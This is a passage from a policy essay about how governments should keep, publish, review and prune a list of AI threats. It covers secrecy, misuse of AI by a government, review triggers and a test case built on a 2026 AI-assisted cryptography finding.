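Tech Policy Press, an online publication, contrasts the order with the rules for medicines, vehicles and environmental permits. In those fields, governments use some combination of published criteria, public consultation and records that courts and journalists can later examine.

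There are good reasons to hide the thresholds and test questions for cyber capabilities, but they don't explain why a government should hide which kinds of threat it considered or why it left some out. Defenders of secrecy can argue that cyber capabilities are different because adversaries also read what is published. A published threshold could show a hostile state which models are worth stealing, and published test questions would let a developer train its model on the answers.

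An official could separate the two like this:

| Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|
| The criteria, and how much harm qualifies a threat | Intelligence about particular attackers |
| The categories, and a general version of each scenario | Which real companies are vulnerable, and how |
| The reason for each exclusion | The sources behind a likelihood estimate |
| What kind of test developers must pass, and who runs it | The test questions, and exact capability levels where these would help attackers |
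| The date of the next review and what could bring it forward | Weaknesses in safeguards that nobody has fixed |

Britain already does something like this by publishing a National Risk Register alongside its classified assessment. The EU Code also asks developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports where necessary to assess or reduce a risk. Developers may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The exception for commercial information is broad, because a company could describe almost any embarrassing test result as commercially sensitive.

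Explaining why a threat was left off the list usually reveals little, since attackers already know, for example, that criminals commit fraud. But it could show them which threats nobody is checking for. Sometimes the reason itself is secret, such as when the police have an undisclosed way to stop a particular attack. The official can then say publicly that the reason is classified and disclose it only to legislators with security clearance.

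Too much secrecy can also mislead the people a warning is meant to protect. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of sensitive American networks to move sooner to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency did not say what had been discovered. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to research Anthropic had published that week, which raised long-term doubts about two of the post-quantum standards. A reader could have concluded that the weakness was in the newer cryptography and put off adopting it.

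Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported the correction a day later. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery concerned algorithms already in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the published research, but he did not name the algorithms. The NSA could have included that explanation in its first announcement without helping attackers much.

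### Threats that come from governments

A government can threaten its own country. The EU Code includes "concentration of power" among the examples developers should consider, but doesn't specify who might concentrate it. The most serious case is a leader who uses AI to seize or keep power illegally.

A leader who tries to take or keep power illegally has always needed many people to obey. When hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in August 1991, they failed partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI could reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. Suppose a president loses an election and won't leave office. The government's AI systems read intercepted messages, identify the organisers of protests, draft arrest warrants and direct drones over the capital. With these systems, a few dozen loyal officials can do work that used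 to take thousands.

The harm could be enormous and hard to reverse. Its likelihood and the model's contribution to it both vary a great deal between countries. The model's contribution depends on how much of this work people would have refused to do. Developers could test part of the scenario by having a tester pose as an official, ask the model to list journalists for detention after a court had forbidden their arrest, and record whether it complied.

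Tractability is more doubtful, because a government might use its own model or order a developer to supply one that never refuses. Governments already have considerable power over developers. According to Hersman, the American government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

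A security agency is badly placed to list this threat, because it would have to describe its own superior as the attacker and its own systems as the weapons. Even staff entirely loyal to the constitution might hesitate to write that down, and the superior could suppress the document anyway. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's related observation that military organisations and autocratic governments tend to judge risks by the danger to the regime rather than to individuals.

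Existing rules don't fill the gap, because the EU's AI Act has a national security exclusion and California's law has a condition about human oversight.

The legislature is a better choice, though its majority may support the leader. One remedy is to let a minority, perhaps a third of the members, put a threat from the government on the watch list and order a study of it. Developers could also publish their claims about this threat, so that people outside the government could read the evidence. The same minority could raise the possibility of a company's own executives misusing an unreleased model to gain political power, which the company is unlikely to suggest.

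### Fixed reviews

A list goes out of date as models improve. The EU Code has three review periods that are easy to confuse:

- Each developer must reassess its safety *framework* at least every 12 months.
- It must update its *report* on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.
- The chairs suggested that the Commission review the *Code itself*, including its four specified threats, at regular intervals such as every two years.

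The 12-month review therefore does not reopen the EU's own list. A developer may find new threats for its own model, but only a change to the Code would make every signatory assess them.

At the rate Narayan gave Parliament, the cyber tasks that models can reliably finish would become about five times as long within a year, so an annual review of the list seems a reasonable minimum. Monthly reviews would leave developers no time to finish one set of tests before the requirements changed.

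Developers' forecasts can help the official decide when to review the list. The Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that passes the next danger level they have defined. If two developers expect to reach a new level in biology next March, the official could review the biological scenarios in January.

### What should trigger an early review

Under the Code, developers must update a model's report without waiting for the annual date if they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. Examples include a material change in what the model can do, and a serious incident or near miss. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An incident or near miss involving a similar model from another company can also require an update.

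An official can write comparable triggers for reopening the list and tie them to the estimates behind each decision. In the water attack, for example, the official gave the gang a 5 percent chance of crossing into the control systems. A test in which novices using a model did this half the time would be a clear trigger. "Significant progress in AI" would be a poor one, because people could disagree about whether it had happened.

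Other useful triggers are the release of a downloadable model with a capability developers had been restricting, and another body's failure to do what it promised. For correlated selling by trading systems, for instance, the trigger could be a supervisor cancelling the planned stress test. Incident reports of the kind Ortega proposes could also be triggers, but mainly for threats already on the list.

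A trigger should start a review rather than add a threat automatically, because early reports are often wrong. The official might have 30 days to decide whether to add the threat. In an emergency, the regulator could add a threat at once, but the addition would lapse after six months unless the legislature or ministers confirmed it. The chairs of the EU drafting group also wanted to limit emergency updates to "very rare and exceptional cases". Without an agreed procedure, the government and developers have to make up the rules as they go, as they did in June 2026 in an episode Hersman compares to a "pickup game".

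### Taking a threat off the list

If threats are only ever added to the list, reviewers will eventually have too little time for each one. But people are tempted to remove threats for the wrong reasons, particularly when a threat is expensive to address or politically awkward.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence for removing a threat from the list, because the safeguards may have prevented them. A change in the world that makes the harm smaller or the model less important would be stronger evidence. Britain removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies from its risk register, and an official might similarly remove the water attack if every water company could run its pumps by hand for a month.

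Four rules would make a careless removal less likely:

1. The official publishes the reason and says which criterion the threat no longer meets.
2. Somebody outside the body that keeps the list checks the evidence.
3. The threat moves to the watch list for at least a year, and developers continue to report incidents involving it.
4. The official names the evidence that would bring it back.

The Code requires developers to keep a changelog for their frameworks and reports, with a version number, a date and the reasons for each change. A government could do the same for its list with little effort, so that anyone could see when a threat was removed from it and who was in office at the time.

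### Testing the list on the December 2026 cryptography finding

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard to solve. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the American government and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. American agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called the threat to systems that protect sensitive information significant.

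Suppose an official had finished a list in 2025 that did not mention cryptography. Whether it covered the discovery would depend on its wording.

| Wording of the list | Does it cover the discovery? |
|---|---|
| EU Code: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example through "automated vulnerability discovery" | Probably, if "vulnerability" includes a flaw in mathematics as well as in software |
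| Executive Order 14409: advanced cyber capabilities | Probably, but the detailed standard is classified |
| California's SB 53: a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Probably not, if people direct the attack |
| A single scenario: a cyberattack on the electricity grid | Only if attackers use the weakness against the grid |

The broad categories work well because each describes a method of attack. A list of targets, such as water, electricity and banks, would have missed a weakness that could affect all of them at once.

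But even if a category covers a threat, developers may not look for it. A developer could satisfy a "cyberattacks" category by testing its model on simulated networks, without asking it to attack an encryption algorithm. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing helps because developers must search for unexpected abilities as well as measure the expected ones. Officials who write narrower scenarios should add a similar requirement and set aside some testing time for it.

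The finding is also an easier test than it looks, because this kind of threat had been public for months, even though the particular weaknesses were new. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use. An official with a trigger for new capabilities could have reopened the cyber scenarios that summer, four months before the NSA's warning.

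Timing is a harder problem than wording. The companies found the weaknesses in unreleased models, but Ortega's duty to report incidents begins only after release. The companies chose to tell the government, but a less careful developer might not have. Once a model has written down a way to break an encryption algorithm, someone can steal the method even if the company never releases the model. A safety case that covers only public release would come too late, so the list should also apply to testing and internal use.

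Safeguards on the models can delay attacks, but the lasting remedy is to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Otto reports that American federal agencies have until 2030. If another developer or a foreign state finds the same weaknesses before then, restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI will not protect anyone who has yet to switch.

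The events that followed show why the choice of decision-maker matters. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency was also considering tighter restrictions. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likened the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA reasonably argues that every additional discovery is another secret somebody could steal. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

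Outsiders can't tell which side is right without knowing how close those adversaries are. The NSA is probably best able to judge that, but its job also includes breaking codes, which raises the suspicion that it wants to keep the weaknesses for its own use. Its public call to replace the weak cryptography counts against this. Legislators with security clearance could examine the evidence and publish whether they agreed with the halt, without naming any algorithms.
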